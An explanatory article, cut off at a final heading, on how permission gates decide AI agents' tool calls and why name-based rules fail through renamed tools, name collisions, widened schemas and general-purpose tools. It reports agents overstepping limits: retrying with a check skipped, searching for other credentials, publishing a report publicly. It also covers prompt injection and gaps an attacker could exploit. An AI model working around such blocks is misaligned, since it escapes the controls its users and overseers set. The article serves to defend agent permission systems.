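# Blocking AI agents' tools by name: how the rules work and why they fail

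## How agents call tools and how permission rules decide

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a named function that the agent can call with arguments. One tool reads a file, another sends a message, and another runs any command it receives. With tools, an agent can do hours of useful work on its own. It can also delete the wrong file or send a private document to a stranger, so the companies that make agents usually let users limit what the tools may do.

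A common way to control an agent's tool calls is a list of permission rules. Each rule pairs a pattern with a decision: allow the call, ask a person, or deny it. The gate, a program between the model and its tools, checks every call against the list before running it. The coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Copilot CLI from GitHub and Gemini CLI from Google have such lists. So do Docker's software for running agents and Microsoft's SRE Agent, which manages cloud systems. A set of deny rules is a blocklist, and other rules decide any call it doesn't match. A set of allow rules is an allowlist if the gate refuses every other call or asks a person about it.

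### One call from start to finish

Suppose a person asks an agent to clear old drafts out of a folder. The application sends the model this request along with a definition of each tool, which includes its name, a plain-language description, and a schema for its arguments. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, the standing text before the conversation. The model's information about each tool therefore comes from text in its prompt.

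The model replies with a structured request that contains a tool's name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which outside programs offer tools to agents. A sample call that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July version has the tool name "search" and one argument, the query "otters". For the drafts, the request would contain the name `files_delete` and the path of a file. The request does not itself delete the file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the name and arguments, runs the code behind that name and adds the result to the conversation. The model then requests another call or finishes. It never receives the tool's code, so it too chooses by name and description.

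The permission gate checks a tool call after the model requests it and before the code runs. It allows the call, holds it until a person answers, or refuses it. If one reply from the model contains several calls, the gate decides on each one. The agent's loop continues after a refusal. Docker's software returns an error to the agent, and in Gemini CLI a rule can include a message that explains the refusal to both the model and the user.

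Permission rules differ from a prompt that tells the model to leave the files alone. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the rules whatever the model tries.

Some tool calls never go through an application's permission check. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and it has usually finished running them before the reply reaches the application. The application's main control over these tools is whether to enable them.

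### Allow, ask and deny

An allow rule lets a matching call run with no prompt, and a deny rule stops it. The outcome of an ask rule depends on who is there to answer, and products differ on what happens when no one is. According to Google's *Policy engine*, Gemini CLI turns "ask" into a refusal when it runs with no person present. Microsoft's SRE Agent has an autonomous mode that approves such calls automatically, according to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*.

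Even when a person is present to answer a permission prompt, they nearly always approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Most prompts are presumably for harmless commands, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users approve dangerous ones. Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The study may overstate the problem, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for a classifier, a second model that judges calls in place of the user. Still, an ask rule that stops only about one dangerous command in seven gives much less protection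 than someone reading the settings file would expect.

That classifier has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026. Claude Code still applies written rules before the classifier, except allow rules so broad that they would permit any code.

If no rule matches a call, a default applies. In Docker's software, the default depends on the session's mode. According to Docker's *Permissions*, when the software can't label an unmatched call as either safe or destructive, strict mode asks for approval, restricted mode denies the call, and autonomous mode lets it run. Microsoft's agent runs an unmatched call unless another setting requires approval. People have long disagreed about which default is wiser.

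### What a pattern can match

The simplest pattern is a tool's exact name as the program uses it internally, which a user may never have seen. For example, Claude Code displays one of its tools as "Stop Task", but the tool's name is `TaskStop`, and a rule for the displayed label matches nothing. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the exact strings for this reason.

Wildcards let one rule cover many names. An asterisk stands for any run of characters, so `read_*` matches every tool whose name begins with `read_`, and a lone `*` matches everything. Even a space can change what a rule covers. In Claude Code, the shell rule `ls *` covers the command that lists a directory, while `ls*` also covers `lsof`, a different program.

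Wildcards matter most with MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. A server chooses its tools' names, and the protocol's specification lets it change the list over time. Products commonly put the server's name before the tool's name so that one pattern can cover all of a server's tools, including any it adds later. Anthropic treats such patterns as riskier in allow rules than in deny rules. An overbroad allow rule may approve a tool that nobody has looked at, which is worse than the inconvenience of blocking too much. Claude Code accepts a deny pattern that matches every tool from every server, but it ignores an allow pattern with a wildcard in the tool name unless the pattern first names a specific server.

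The name of a general-purpose tool, such as a command shell or script runner, gives even less information about what a call will do, because the effect depends on the arguments. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* notes that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, such as deleting files or making network requests. A rule that matches only the tool's name allows or denies all of these actions together. Most products therefore also let rules match the text of the command. For example, Docker's rules can allow the shell only for commands that begin with `ls`.

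Many users write broader rules. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python with any arguments, which it considers much the same in practice.

### The running example

A small invented agent makes the mechanism easier to follow. It has six tools: `files_read`, `files_write`, `files_delete`, `mail_send`, `web_fetch` and `run_script`. The first five do roughly what their names suggest, and `run_script` is a general-purpose tool that runs any script the model writes. The user has written four rules, in this order:

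- R1: allow `files_*`
- R2: deny `*_delete`
- R3: ask `mail_send`
- R4: ask `*`

The gate checks all deny rules first, then all allow rules, then all ask rules, and stops at the first match. Docker and Microsoft use the same order.

The gate refuses a call to `files_delete` because the name matches R2, the only deny rule. The name also matches R1, but the gate stops before checking that rule. `files_read` matches R1 but not R2, so the call runs. `mail_send` matches neither, so the gate moves on to the ask rules and finds a match in R3.

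| Tool | Rules whose pattern matches | Rule that decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `files_read` | R1, R4 | R1 | allow |
| `files_write` | R1, R4 | R1 | allow |
| `files_delete` | R1, R2, R4 | R2 | deny |
| `mail_send` | R3, R4 | R3 | ask |
| `web_fetch` | R4 | R4 | ask |
| `run_script` | R4 | R4 | ask |

The default never applies here because R4 matches every name. If the user removed R4, the product's default would apply to `web_fetch` and `run_script`. The result also depends on the order in which the gate checks the rules, which varies between products. A gate that used the first match from the top of the list would reach R1 first and let the deletion run.

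### Hiding a tool and blocking a call

A deny rule can take effect at two points. The gate can leave the tool's definition out of the prompt, so the model has no indication that the tool exists, or it can include the definition and refuse the call when the model makes it.

In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists only of a tool name hides the tool from the model, while one that also includes a pattern for the arguments leaves the tool visible and blocks matching calls. Gemini CLI makes the same distinction. Copilot CLI has separate options for hiding and blocking, and GitHub recommends hiding so that the model doesn't waste turns trying tools it isn't allowed to use.

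Hiding works only on whole tools. A user who wants the agent to run some scripts but not others has to leave `run_script` visible and block the calls that would run the others. When a call is blocked, the model learns from the refusal that it can't do the task that way, but it still has the task to finish. A model that never saw `files_delete` gets no refusal, but it has the same task and will look for a way to do it with the tools it can see. In the running example, the gate hides no tools, so all six definitions stay in the prompt and R2 takes effect when the model calls `files_delete`.

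### Why an agent makes calls that nobody wants

Sometimes the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

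An agent that runs into an obstacle may also try another way to complete its task. When a deployment failed a preliminary check, one of Anthropic's agents tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A third could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it started to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic considers this behaviour overeager, not hostile. None of these obstacles was a permission rule, but a gate's refusal reaches the model in much the same form, as a message that the call failed. Anthropic seems to expect models to respond to refusals in the same way. When its classifier blocks a call, the program instructs the model not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the program stops the model and refers the matter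 to the user.

The remaining source is prompt injection, in which the agent follows text in a file, a web page or a tool's output as if it were an instruction, so someone else chooses the call. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warned in March that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data. Anthropic also lists a model with a goal of its own, but wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice.

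A gate refuses a blocked call whether it comes from a mistake, an agent looking for another route, or an attacker, but the difference matters a lot to the person writing the rules. An agent that has made a mistake will probably make the obvious call, such as `files_delete` on the wrong file, and R2 stops it. An agent looking for another route will try the tools that are left, and an attacker who knows which tools the agent has can target a gap in the rules from the start.

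### Names and effects

The user who wrote R2 presumably wanted to avoid losing files, but R2 only checks whether a tool's name ends with seven particular characters, not what the tool does. Microsoft introduces its own policies with the example "deny all delete commands", which describes an effect, but then supplies patterns that look for the word "delete" at a certain place in a command. In the running example, R1 allows `files_write` without a prompt, even though it can replace the contents of a file with nothing.

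*Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that a deny rule on the usual deletion command means an agent can never delete the user's files. According to the slides, such rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start, which only a sandbox (a set of limits imposed by the operating system) can confine. This leaves open how well rules about names can protect a user against an effect, such as the deletion of files.

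Network engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for some thirty years. A firewall filters network traffic, which travels in packets. Each packet begins with a header whose fields include the sender's address, the destination address, the protocol and a port number that indicates which service the packet is for. A firewall rule pairs a pattern over those fields with a decision, such as "deny any packet to port 23", the port for an old remote-login service called Telnet. The firewall checks an ordered list of rules, usually applies the first match, and uses a default for packets that match none. A tool's name and arguments correspond to the header fields, and in the July 2026 version of MCP the tool's name does travel in a header of the web request. Firewall rules can also fail in the same way as tool rules, because port 23 means Telnet only by convention and anyone can run Telnet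 on another port. But firewall rules are easier to write in one respect, because internet standards fix which fields a packet has and where they appear, while a tool's maker can give it any name.

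## When a tool's name does not identify the tool

R2 in the running example denies every tool whose name ends in `_delete`, but the user who wrote it does not control those names. The company that makes an agent names its built-in tools, and the maker of each MCP server names the rest. If a server comes from a plugin, an add-on package, Claude Code prefixes the server's tool names with the plugin's name as well as the server's, so rules for the server `database-tools` from `my-plugin` have to begin with `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools`. A company may also run a gateway, a program that passes traffic between agents and MCP servers, and the gateway can change the names again. None of these parties has to check the user's rules before changing a name. A rule therefore works only while the name keeps the meaning it had when the user wrote the rule.

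### A server renames a tool

Suppose the maker of the files server renames `files_delete` to `files_remove` for clarity, without changing the code behind it. The next time the agent's program requests the tool list, it receives the new name and puts it in the prompt, so the model can still call the tool. When the model next tries to delete a file, the gate checks the deny rules first. R2 only matches names that end in `_delete`, so it doesn't block the call. The gate then checks the allow rules, where `files_*` in R1 matches, and lets the deletion run without asking for approval, even though it used to refuse the same action and nobody has edited a rule.

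R1 is as much at fault as R2. If the user had allowed `files_read` and `files_write` by their exact names, `files_remove` would have matched only R4, and the gate would have prompted the user.

Merging tools makes the problem harder. In October 2025, GitHub consolidated its MCP server's pull-request tools into "fewer, more powerful tools" and told users that any missing tool had probably been merged into one of the new ones or removed from the default set (GitHub, 2025). A rule written for one of the old tools has no exact equivalent after a merge. If the files server merged its three tools into a single `files_manage` tool that took the operation as an argument, a rule that matched only the name could not block deleting without also blocking reading.

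GitHub's *Tool Renaming Guide* instructs developers to record an alias whenever they rename a tool. The server then resolves the old name to the new one, so users whose server configuration requests the old name don't get errors. Deny rules in the agent's own settings are in a different program, which compares them with the name the server now lists, so the alias does not help a rule that uses the old name. Gemini CLI does apply aliases to rules, but in a narrower case. If a rule uses the old name of a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent can call), it still matches, because Google chose both names and can link them.

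### What the protocol promises about names

The current version of the MCP specification, from July 2026, does little to guarantee that a name identifies a particular tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the name as a unique identifier, but it only recommends uniqueness, and only within one server. Its other rules for names cover length and permitted characters, and none of them requires a name to keep its meaning.

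The agent's program can detect a change by requesting the tool list again. Each list now comes with a period during which the program may reuse its copy, five minutes in the specification's example. The program can also subscribe to change notices, which became opt-in with the July version, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. A server that supports the notices should send them but doesn't have to. A notice indicates only that the list has changed, so the program has to fetch the new list and work out what is different.

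The July version still allows a server's tool list to depend on the user's credentials, but no longer allows it to vary from one connection to another or as a side effect of other requests. Two connections with the same credentials should therefore get the same tools at any given time.

### Rules that match nothing

After the renaming, R2 is still in the settings file and looks as if it works. A rule can also look valid but fail from the day the user writes it. Claude Code's documentation describes several ways this can happen besides using the displayed label "Stop Task".

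Server names are one source of trouble. Claude Code replaces dots and spaces in them with underscores, so a rule for a server configured as `my.server` has to use `my_server`. It also puts a double underscore between the server's name and the tool's, which makes some names ambiguous. If a user has two servers, `reports` and `reports__v2`, an allow rule for `mcp__reports` covers only the tools of `reports`, but a deny or ask rule covers both servers. Anthropic chose the more restrictive reading in each case, so a user who wants to block only `reports` has to list its tools one by one or rename a server.

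The same kind of ambiguity has a worse result in Gemini CLI. Its parser splits a tool's full name at the first underscore after the prefix `mcp_`. The tool `search` on the server `my_server` has the full name `mcp_my_server_search`, which the parser splits into a server called `my` and a tool called `server_search`. A rule that denies everything from `my_server` may then match nothing. Google warns that policies can "fail silently" in this way and advises users to keep underscores out of server names. It also recommends giving the server's name in a separate field of the rule, which is more robust than combining both names in one string.

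A rule can also fail when a product uses a second tool for the same job. Cowork, a part of the Claude desktop app, runs shell commands through `mcp__workspace__bash` instead of Claude Code's built-in `Bash`. If a company's rule against `Bash` were applied literally, it would not block shell commands in Cowork. Claude Code therefore applies a rule that denies all of `Bash` to the Cowork tool as well, and does the same for web fetching. It never extends allow rules this way. This fix depends on Anthropic knowing that both tools run shell commands, and Anthropic can't know this about every tool that an outside server offers.

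Some rules do nothing even though they have the right tool name and a sensible pattern. Claude Code accepts the deny rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but the search tool Grep can still search the `docs` folder because the program checks file access only against rules for `Read` and `Edit`. To block the search, the user has to write `Read(docs/**)`. Path rules for `Write` and `Glob` have the same defect. Rules that restrict which model a subagent uses can also fail. `Agent(model:opus)` matches only the short name `opus`, not the model's full identifier, and no model rule matches a call that leaves the model out.

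Claude Code catches some of these mistakes at start-up by warning about any deny or ask rule whose tool name matches no tool it knows. However, it exempts names that contain an underscore or an asterisk, presumably because it can't know at start-up what a server will list later. The name of every MCP tool begins with `mcp__`, so the exemption covers the names that outsiders choose and can change. In the running example, Claude Code would not warn about R2 after the renaming, or about a rule with the exact name `files_delete`.

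Users can notice a broken allow rule because the agent asks for permission they thought they had given. In July 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor noticed such prompts and reported them on its forum as *permissions.json MCP wildcard allowlist entries are not honoured, while exact entries execute*. The cause was a recent change that made Cursor skip the user's personal allowlist altogether, rather than a problem with wildcards, and a later version fixed it. If a program stopped reading a user's deny rules, no extra prompts would appear, and the user might not find out until the agent had done damage.

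### Gateways that rename tools

The software company MuleSoft sells a gateway that can filter tools by name and rename them. MuleSoft's *Configuring MCP Access Control Policies* describes three policies that an administrator can stack. The first allows or blocks tools by name for everybody, the second changes tools' names and descriptions so that the model understands them better, and the third gives each client its own subset of the tools. MuleSoft advises putting them in that order, with the first nearest the server.

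Suppose an administrator renames `files_delete` to `discard_draft`. According to MuleSoft's *MCP Tool Mapping Policy*, the gateway changes the name when it sends the tool list to the client and restores the original when it forwards a call to the server. The name a policy receives therefore depends on whether the policy runs before or after the renaming step.

| Where the rule is | Name in the advised order | Name if renaming comes before the filter |
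|---|---|---|
| Filter for everybody | `files_delete` | `discard_draft` |
| Rules for each client | `discard_draft` | `discard_draft` |
| The user's own agent | `discard_draft` | `discard_draft` |

MuleSoft gives the order but leaves administrators to work out which name each rule must use. A wrong name has different effects in block rules and allow rules. According to MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy*, a filter that contains only block rules permits every name they don't match. If the administrator puts the renaming step before the filter, a block rule for `files_delete` matches nothing, and the filter permits the tool. A filter that contains allow rules blocks every name they don't match, so a renamed tool disappears and users soon report it missing. R2 in the user's own agent fails in either order, because the agent receives only the name `discard_draft`.

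Renaming tools at a gateway can also make rules more reliable. MuleSoft suggests adding a server prefix to every tool's name, or converting names from different servers to one style, so that `fetchWeather` and `retrieveUser` become `get_weather` and `get_user`. An administrator can then write one pattern for all of them. But the gateway changes only the names that the administrator's list covers, so if the server's maker renames `fetchWeather`, the new name reaches the client unchanged.

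### Two servers with one tool name

Under the MCP specification, tool names should be unique within a server but need not be unique across servers, so two servers can both offer a tool called `search`. The client is responsible for telling them apart, and the specification suggests adding a server identifier as a prefix. It warns against using the name that the server reports for itself, because another server may report the same name.

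Putting the server's name in front of a tool's name helps only if the program also uses that prefix to run the call. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports a test of Cursor with two servers that each offered `send_email`. Cursor added the prefixes, and the model could choose either tool. But Cursor ignored the prefix when it ran the call and always used whichever tool came first in its list, which followed the order of the user's configuration file. A user who approved one server's tool could therefore have run the other's.

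The two servers may also deserve different amounts of trust. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) separates collisions between equally trusted servers from those in which a less trusted server offers a name that a trusted one already has, such as a community server with its own `delete_file`. Each server's list may be accurate, so checking one server at a time can't find the problem, which arises only when a program merges the lists. In the running example, R1 mentions no server, so if the user later connects a second server for another purpose and it also offers `files_export`, R1 allows that tool too.

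### The same name with different behaviour

A tool can keep its name and start doing something else. Some changes are visible in the tool's definition. Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's machine, has a tool called `execute_command`. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a release that added an argument, `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule about a command's text assumes a particular interpreter, and the same text can have a different meaning in another.

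Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between releases. In 580 of these, every old call stayed valid, and 412 of the 580 let the agent pass input that the earlier schema had ruled out. Most of the newly accepted input was probably harmless, but the researchers judged that at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that decides what a tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. A few servers accounted for most of these changes. The same releases introduced 907 new tools, which allow patterns for whole servers would have covered automatically.

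The researchers then checked whether eight products, including agents, software libraries and a scanner, ask the user for approval again when an approved tool's schema widens. They could determine the behaviour of six, none of which asks again. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to an identifier it derives from the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the schema changes.

Other changes don't appear in a call at all. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) examined two releases of GitHub's MCP server. Both accept a call to `create_repository` that gives only a name for the new repository, but version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. A model might read the version 1.4 definition and correctly leave out the privacy setting. If an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the same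 call creates a public repository. When they tested this on a small cluster, with a recorder in place of the real GitHub, every waiting call produced a request for a public repository after the rollback. No rule about the tool's name or arguments could have caught the change, because both stayed the same.

In the GitHub case, a program could have detected that the definitions differed, but Kim and Kang also found releases that had the same relevant definition but different effects. An older version of the reference server for Git, the version-control program, misread one argument as an option and created a file, while the patched version rejected the same call. One release of DBHub, a server for databases, changed data even in read-only mode, and a later release refused to. In both cases the newer release was safer, so the risk comes from going back to an old release or never upgrading from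 it.

The public MCP registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it is harder to say how often servers change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the 8,900 servers with more than one registered version as of August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, but even a reworded description counts as a change. A more worrying 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same registered identity, which may mean a new owner or just a new hosting company. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) reports that 75.2% of all servers showed no change to their registry entries over 89 days, though many of them joined during that period and so had less time to change. Neither study measured how often makers rename tools.

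### Ports, paths and labels

Tool names are only conventions, like the port numbers in firewall rules, but they have no equivalent of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's public register of which service belongs on which port.

Tool rules are also more fragile than port rules because a changed name is harder to notice than a changed port. If someone moves a service to a new port, the programs that use it generally stop working until somebody gives them the new number. If someone renames a tool, the agent's model reads the new name in the tool list and uses it straight away, so no failure alerts the person who wrote the rules.

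A closer comparison comes from AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that limit which files a program may use. An AppArmor rule identifies a file by its path, meaning its folder and name. SELinux attaches a label to the file, and its rules refer to labels. If someone renames a secret file, an AppArmor rule for the old path no longer covers it, but the label normally stays with the file, so the SELinux rule still applies. R2 fails in the same way as the AppArmor rule.

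Labels can be wrong after a file is updated. Many programs update a file by writing a complete new copy and replacing the old file with it. A path rule still covers the new copy because it has the same name, but the new copy's label depends on how the program created it. Labels also depend partly on names, since SELinux usually assigns the initial labels from a table of paths. For tools, a rule tied to a name still applies to that name if the code behind it changes, while a rule tied to a permanent identifier still applies to the tool if it is renamed. A user who wants to prevent deletions has reason to worry about both kinds of change.

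### Ways to fix a tool's identity

The simplest remedy is to pin the version, which means installing one release of a server and taking no update until somebody has reviewed it. This prevents surprise renaming by software on the user's own machine, but not by a remote server, whose operator chooses what it runs. Even installed software can behave differently while its version stays pinned. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same test inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools stopped matching their recorded responses although the pinned versions hadn't changed, three of them after a reinstallation of the same version. Not every such change is suspicious, because a tool that returns live data will give different answers over time. A pin also preserves old faults, such as the one in the Git server.

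A program can instead store a fingerprint of each tool's definition and ask the user again when it changes. In the running example, such a program would treat `files_remove` as a new tool and ask about it before R1 could allow it. But this approach can produce too many questions. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, a fingerprint of the full definition would have led to 2,004 questions about existing tools, 807 of them only because a title or description had changed. A fingerprint of the input schema alone would have led to 1,197. Their own method asks only if the new schema may permit something that the old one didn't, which reduces the number to 645. They did not measure how many of those questions a user would find pointless. Since people approve nearly every prompt, a method that asks less often may well protect them better than one that asks about every change.

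Signing a tool's definition protects against forgery. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that makers sign each version of a definition and that users approve every new version. This is meant to stop makers from winning approval with a harmless tool and then altering it, knowing that clients typically don't check the definition again. In *MCPS*, a draft submitted to the body that publishes internet standards, Sharif (2026) proposes a security layer around MCP that would also protect definitions. A signature shows who issued a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code does what the definition describes. The maker of the files server would sign the definition of `files_remove` in good faith.

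Pinning, fingerprinting or signing a tool's definition does not detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the definition stays the same. Ameur and colleagues staged such a change, and none of the methods they compared, including their own, detected it. Kim and Kang analyse the source code of two releases to decide whether a pending call would have the same effect in both. In a test with six calls, their system completed the three that would still create something private and blocked the three that would now create something public. Exact pinning blocked all six. Kim and Kang's method needs the source code and a reviewed profile for each server, so it suits a company with a few important servers better than a person who installs many.

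Chen and colleagues identify a tool by its behaviour instead. Their program records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test calls and later checks whether the tool still gives them. Some firewalls similarly identify an application by the contents of its traffic, whatever port it uses. In an experiment with an agent and tools that had secretly changed, the checks reduced the number of tasks with corrupted inputs from 15 of 16 to 9. Two of the tools always passed, because no test call reached the behaviour that had changed. The checks also can't detect a tool that gives the right answers while sending a copy of the data elsewhere. Testing `files_delete` also requires a disposable copy of the files, because a real test has to delete something.

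A permanent identifier would deal with renaming most directly. An MCP tool definition has no such field, only the name and a title for display. If the protocol added one, the user could deny the deletion tool by its identifier, and the rule would still block it after its name changed to `files_remove`. The maker would still assign the identifier, and would have to decide what happens to it when two tools merge. The user would also lose some of R2's coverage. Its pattern, `*_delete`, covers deletion tools the user has never heard of, provided their makers chose that word, whereas a list of identifiers covers only tools that somebody has already examined.

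## When many tools can do what a rule forbids

Even if every tool had a unique, permanent name, so that R2 reliably stopped `files_delete`, the user's files would be only a little safer. R1 would still let `files_write` replace a finished report with empty text.

A blocklist covers an effect incompletely if it blocks some but not all of the calls that produce the effect. It must block at least one, because a blocklist with no rule against an effect may not be meant to prevent it. The running example has no deny rule for anything that sends mail, so it would be odd to call it a failed attempt to prevent mail. R2, however, blocks one way of destroying files, and a user who does that presumably cares about the others.

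Whether a list covers an effect also depends on how one describes the effect. The table groups the tools in the running example by what the gate does with them.

| Effect | Denied | Put to a person | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file disappears from its folder | `files_delete` | `run_script` | none |
| A file's contents are lost | `files_delete` | `run_script` | `files_write` |

R2 doesn't fully cover either effect. If the user only minds files disappearing, the call it misses at least triggers a prompt. If the user minds losing their contents, which is more likely, one of the calls it misses runs without a prompt.

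The second gap is hard to close. Denying `files_write` would stop the agent from saving any work. A rule against writing empty text would miss a call that replaces the report with a single letter. The user could require a permission prompt before every write, but people approve nearly all such prompts. Because writing files is useful, the user might have left the gap open even after noticing it.

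### Tools that can do almost anything

The first five tools in the running example have few effects, and a user could list those effects in several minutes. Nobody could write such a list for `run_script`. A script can delete a file, overwrite it, or start another program that does either. An unlimited number of different scripts could destroy the same report, and the model can write a new one at any time. The set of such scripts also grows each time the user installs a program that a script can start.

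Matching the text of a script has the same problem as matching tool names, because the words in a script are also names that somebody chose. Suppose the user adds a rule that denies `run_script` if the script contains the word "delete". The rule blocks a harmless script that searches a document for that word, but misses a script that calls a function named "remove". The user also has to think of many more names than when matching tools.

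A more sophisticated check can't solve this completely. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no gate can correctly decide, for every script, whether running it would delete a file. A gate can block every script it can't verify as safe, but it will then block many harmless ones.

Sometimes the user can't block a program because the agent's task depends on it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on fluid-flow simulation software. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed models, which the agent must not read because whatever it reads leaves the machine in a transcript. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to read the same files to build the software. But a compiler can also print a file it is given, so the agent can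 run it and read the output. Roy's permission rules match a command's text and a path, so they can't express the rule he wanted, which depends on which program is reading and where the contents go.

Roy listed fifteen kinds of route by which the protected text could reach the agent, and his permission rules covered three. In some of the others, a program the rules already permitted would read the text: the compiler, a build recipe, the version-control program with its stored copies of old files, or an MCP server with its own file reader. Roy worked out most of this classification from the documentation and his own settings, and saw only two of the routes refused in practice. His list shows that one real configuration has these kinds of gap, but not how often an agent would use them.

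### Rules that name the file

A rule can also name the thing to protect instead of a long list of programs that could touch it. Claude Code's rules for reading and editing files work this way. According to Anthropic, a deny rule for a path covers the agent's built-in file tools, the shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, and any shell redirection that reads from or writes to that path.

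It still depends on the file's path appearing where the gate can detect it. The rule doesn't apply to a command that searches a whole folder without naming the files in it, or to a script that opens files itself. VS Code can ask for approval before an agent edits a sensitive file, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools.

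Rules about websites have the same limit. Claude Code users can restrict its web-fetching tool to certain domains, but Anthropic points out that an agent with shell access can still reach any address through other programs. If the user in the running example denied `web_fetch`, a script could still fetch the page once somebody approved the script.

### How complete real blocklists are

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often people's blocklists have such gaps. They collected 1,709 lists with 13,332 rules from projects on GitHub: 1,000 lists for Claude Code, 573 for the open-source agent OpenCode, and 136 for OpenAI's Codex. They looked at seven file operations and defined each by its result, whatever command produced it. For example, a command counts as reading a file if the file's contents appear in the command's output.

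Chen and Lin say a list fully blocks an operation if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform it. A complete list can therefore become incomplete when somebody installs another program. They used a standard installation of Debian, a common version of Linux.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked an operation at all blocked it incompletely, depending on the operation. Chen and Lin also counted how many more commands a list would have to block to cover each operation fully.

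| Operation | Fewest commands to add | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Change a file's access permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The differences between the rows matter as much as the overall rate. A careful user could complete a rule about access permissions in a minute by adding three commands, though a new program could make it incomplete again. A complete rule about reading files would need another 217, which nobody is likely to add by hand. The number is probably so high because almost any program that takes a file as input may print some of it, if only in an error message. The narrow range for reading suggests that the most thorough of the incomplete lists blocked only about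 twenty more reading commands than the least thorough.

The gaps are real, since Chen and Lin counted a command only after a test run had produced the effect. They probably missed some commands, so they describe their figures as a lower bound. A working developer's computer usually has more programs than a fresh installation, which would add gaps.

The study may also make the lists look worse than they are because Chen and Lin inferred the purpose of the rules from the rules themselves, without asking the people who wrote them. They reasoned that people who want to stop an operation will block at least one obvious command for it and will keep the list short so that it doesn't interrupt their work. This is plausible for a list of six commands that all print the same secret file, but less so for a list that blocks a programming language's interpreter. Chen and Lin treat that block as aimed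 at several file operations, because a script can perform them all. Somebody who blocked Python only because the project uses another language could therefore count as having tried and failed to stop the agent from reading files.

The sample also consists mostly of small projects. Of the 1,709 lists, 1,629 came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), and only 11 came from repositories with 1,000 or more. Those popular projects had the lowest rate of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but with so few lists this could easily be chance. Even the lowest rate in any group was above 44%. The study is good evidence about the lists individual developers write, but weaker evidence about the rules a large company's security staff would write.

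Chen and Lin did not test network operations because that would have required simulated servers. Their study therefore has no figures on agents sending private data to someone else, which is one of the effects users fear most.

### When a gap lets a call run

A call that a blocklist misses doesn't necessarily run. In the running example, R2 misses `run_script`, but R4 sends it to a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most shell commands, while auto mode has a classifier review actions. In Codex, the rules decide which commands may run outside a sandbox, so a command that matches no rule doesn't automatically get free access to the machine.

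Chen and Lin answer that people approve almost every command they are prompted about, so the blocklist has to provide most of the protection. This is a fair objection to relying on prompts, but it doesn't apply to the classifier or the sandbox. A missing rule therefore matters little if the user has chosen a mode in which something else reviews each command, but a great deal if commands that match no rule run.

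Missing a command that reads files is in one way more worrying than missing one that deletes them, because the user may get no prompt when it runs. Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only, and in Manual mode it normally runs them without asking. A separate rule for the file's path may still protect the file, because Claude Code applies such rules to the file commands it recognises. Chen and Lin studied rules about commands, so some projects in their sample may have been better protected than their command lists suggest.

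Chen and Lin also count a list with one obscure gap as incomplete, just like a list with two hundred gaps. This is reasonable because they assume an attacker who knows the rules and can choose the agent's commands, and such an attacker needs only one gap. Without an attacker, a short list of common commands will still stop most mistakes, and an agent looking for another way to finish its task will probably try the second or third most common command before the most obscure one.

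### Why authors leave gaps

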